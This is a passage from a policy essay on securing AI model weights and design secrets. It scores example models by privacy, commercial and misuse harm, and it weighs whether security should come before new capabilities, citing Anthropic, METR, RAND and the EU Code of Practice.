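| A model fine-tuned on patient records | 3 | 0 | 1 | Blackmailer or dishonest employee | SL3 |
| A bank's fraud detector | 1 | 2 | 1 | Organised criminals, perhaps with an insider | SL3 |
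| A frontier model with dangerous cyber or biological abilities | 2 | 3 | 3 | A leading state | SL4, then SL5 when possible |

The three scores diverge most for the shop and the hospital. A company that protected models according to their commercial value would guard the shop's recommendation model better than the hospital's model, which was trained on patient records. Averaging the scores hardly helps, because the shop gets 1.0 and the hospital 1.3. The highest score is a better guide, because a model's low commercial value doesn't reduce the harm to a patient whose diagnosis leaks.

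The highest score isn't enough by itself to decide the level of protection either. The hospital model and the frontier model both have a 3, but a foreign intelligence service is much less likely to make the hospital model a top priority. Building an SL5 facility for it would waste money that the hospital could spend on care. That would change if the patients included senior politicians or soldiers.

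The recommendation model's privacy score depends on what the shop sells. Such models often hold a separate set of numbers for each customer. The numbers reveal little if the shop sells garden furniture, but if it sells medicines, they could suggest which customers have an illness, and the score might rise to 2 or 3 even though the software is identical.

The scores can also help a company decide when to reduce the harm a leak could do instead of adding more security. The hospital can remove names from the training data, leave out the rarest cases or train with differential privacy. Unlike stronger security, these steps limit the harm even after the model is stolen. If they cut the privacy score from 3 to 1, a thief would get little private information.

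Quick replacement may be the most useful protection for the fraud detector. Suppose criminals attempt €10 million of fraud a month and the detector stops 90% of it, so €1 million gets through. After a leak, the criminals learn to evade the detector and it stops only 60%, so €4 million gets through, €3 million more than before. If the bank needs three months to replace the detector, the leak costs it €9 million. If it has a second model ready and switches within two weeks, the leak costs it about €1.5 million. The second model must use different signals, or the same tricks may work on it too.

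A developer of a frontier model has fewer ways to limit the damage. It can remove dangerous biological texts from the training data, but it can't easily make a model good at programming and bad at attacking software. Once the weights are stolen, it can't replace the thief's copy. These limits are the best reason to spend so much more on preventing theft.

A company should rescore its models when circumstances change. For example, the frontier model's misuse score falls if someone publishes an equally dangerous model, but the hospital model's privacy score stays the same because releasing another model doesn't reveal the hospital's patients' diagnoses.

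### Should the architecture be secret too?

The three laws give little guidance on protecting architectures. The GDPR normally doesn't apply to them. Recital 115 of the AI Act mentions algorithms, but the Code's detailed measures concern the weights. NIS2 covers the systems that hold the design files but doesn't indicate how valuable those files are.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a separate scale for design secrets, with five "insight security levels" and 44 routes of attack. Design secrets need their own scale because they are spread over code, documents, messages and people's memories, whereas a developer can keep its weights in a few guarded places.

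A secret is much more likely to leak when more people know it. If 500 employees know a training method and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it each year, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 39%. If only 50 know it, the chance is 5%. These figures assume that employees act independently, which is doubtful, since a competitor who hires one of them may well hire their colleagues. Anthropic's plans for ASL-3 applied the same idea by basing staff access to training techniques on their role.

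But wide secrecy leads engineers to repeat mistakes because they can't see each other's work, and it prevents outside researchers from checking a design for safety problems. A company also shouldn't rely on a secret architecture to protect its weights, because a thief may be able to infer the design from the weight file. The shop, the hospital and many banks probably use published architectures, so hiding them would achieve almost nothing.

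A frontier developer has a stronger case for secrecy, but only for some of its methods and mainly against states, which have the chips to use them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that disclosure could in some cases make dangerous abilities easier to obtain. The developer should identify the few unpublished methods that matter most and limit who knows them, but it need not protect every configuration file as strictly as the weights.

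### Should security come before the capability?

Some people want developers to have the protection ready before they train a dangerous model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued this for safeguards in general in November 2026. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), he is open to limits on computing power for AI research but prefers to block new models until their developers have matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for building the safeguards. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced concerned misuse and monitoring, but the company had also postponed a training run to improve its protection against weight theft.

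The best argument for this position is that a secure data centre takes years to build, while a single training run can produce a new ability within months. Anthropic, for example, determined in November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated research, nearly eight months before the deadline for its main list of security improvements. It may even have noticed late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

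Some critics think even SL4 would be too weak by then. A reader who commented on *The Checklist: What Succeeding at AI Safety Will Involve* argued that states would make it a top priority to steal AI that could greatly accelerate research. SL4 isn't designed to stop an operation that a state prioritizes this highly.

The usual objection to a voluntary pause is that a company that waits alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. This objection is serious, but it is much weaker against a law that binds every leading developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) accordingly proposes legislation as well as voluntary steps. Legislation would still have to deal with developers in countries that don't adopt similar rules. The objection also doesn't apply to work that can begin without a pause, such as designing the next data centre so that its owner can isolate it later.

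Others worry more that security is expensive and slows research. Suppose isolation makes 1,000 researchers 20% less productive, and each costs €500,000 a year. The developer loses €100 million worth of work a year, before paying for guards or hardware. Some of the lost work would be safety research. Isolation would also make it harder to give outside testers the suitable access that the Code expects, including, where appropriate, access to a model's internal calculations and to a version with few safeguards. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would most affect productivity and collaboration.

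These burdens are a good reason to reserve SL5 for very few models and to test measures before imposing them, but not to stay at SL2 with a model that could help cause a pandemic. Developers can also reduce the burden by letting researchers run experiments on the weights through restricted software, so that most researchers never need to copy them. A separate RAND study of how the nuclear, chemical and health sectors enforce security standards includes proportionality among its guiding principles. A rule that treated the shop like the frontier developer would quickly lose support.

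A third group doubts that secrecy is worth much when anyone can download a model that is only months behind. This is hard to dispute for a model no better than a free one, and both RAND and the Code accept it. Even for a better model, expensive protection may preserve a lead of only a few months.

However, the gap for a particular ability can differ from the average. Open models lag about twice as far in cybersecurity as on general benchmarks. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, the longer gap gives the software's makers time to fix them before criminals have the same ability. A specialised biological model may have no open equivalent, particularly if other developers decide publishing one is too dangerous.

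The argument also depends on a developer buying security again for each model, but a secure data centre can protect this year's model until free ones catch up, and then protect its successor. Its cost should be compared with the value of the leads of all the models it will hold, which could be far more than the value of a single lead of three or four months.
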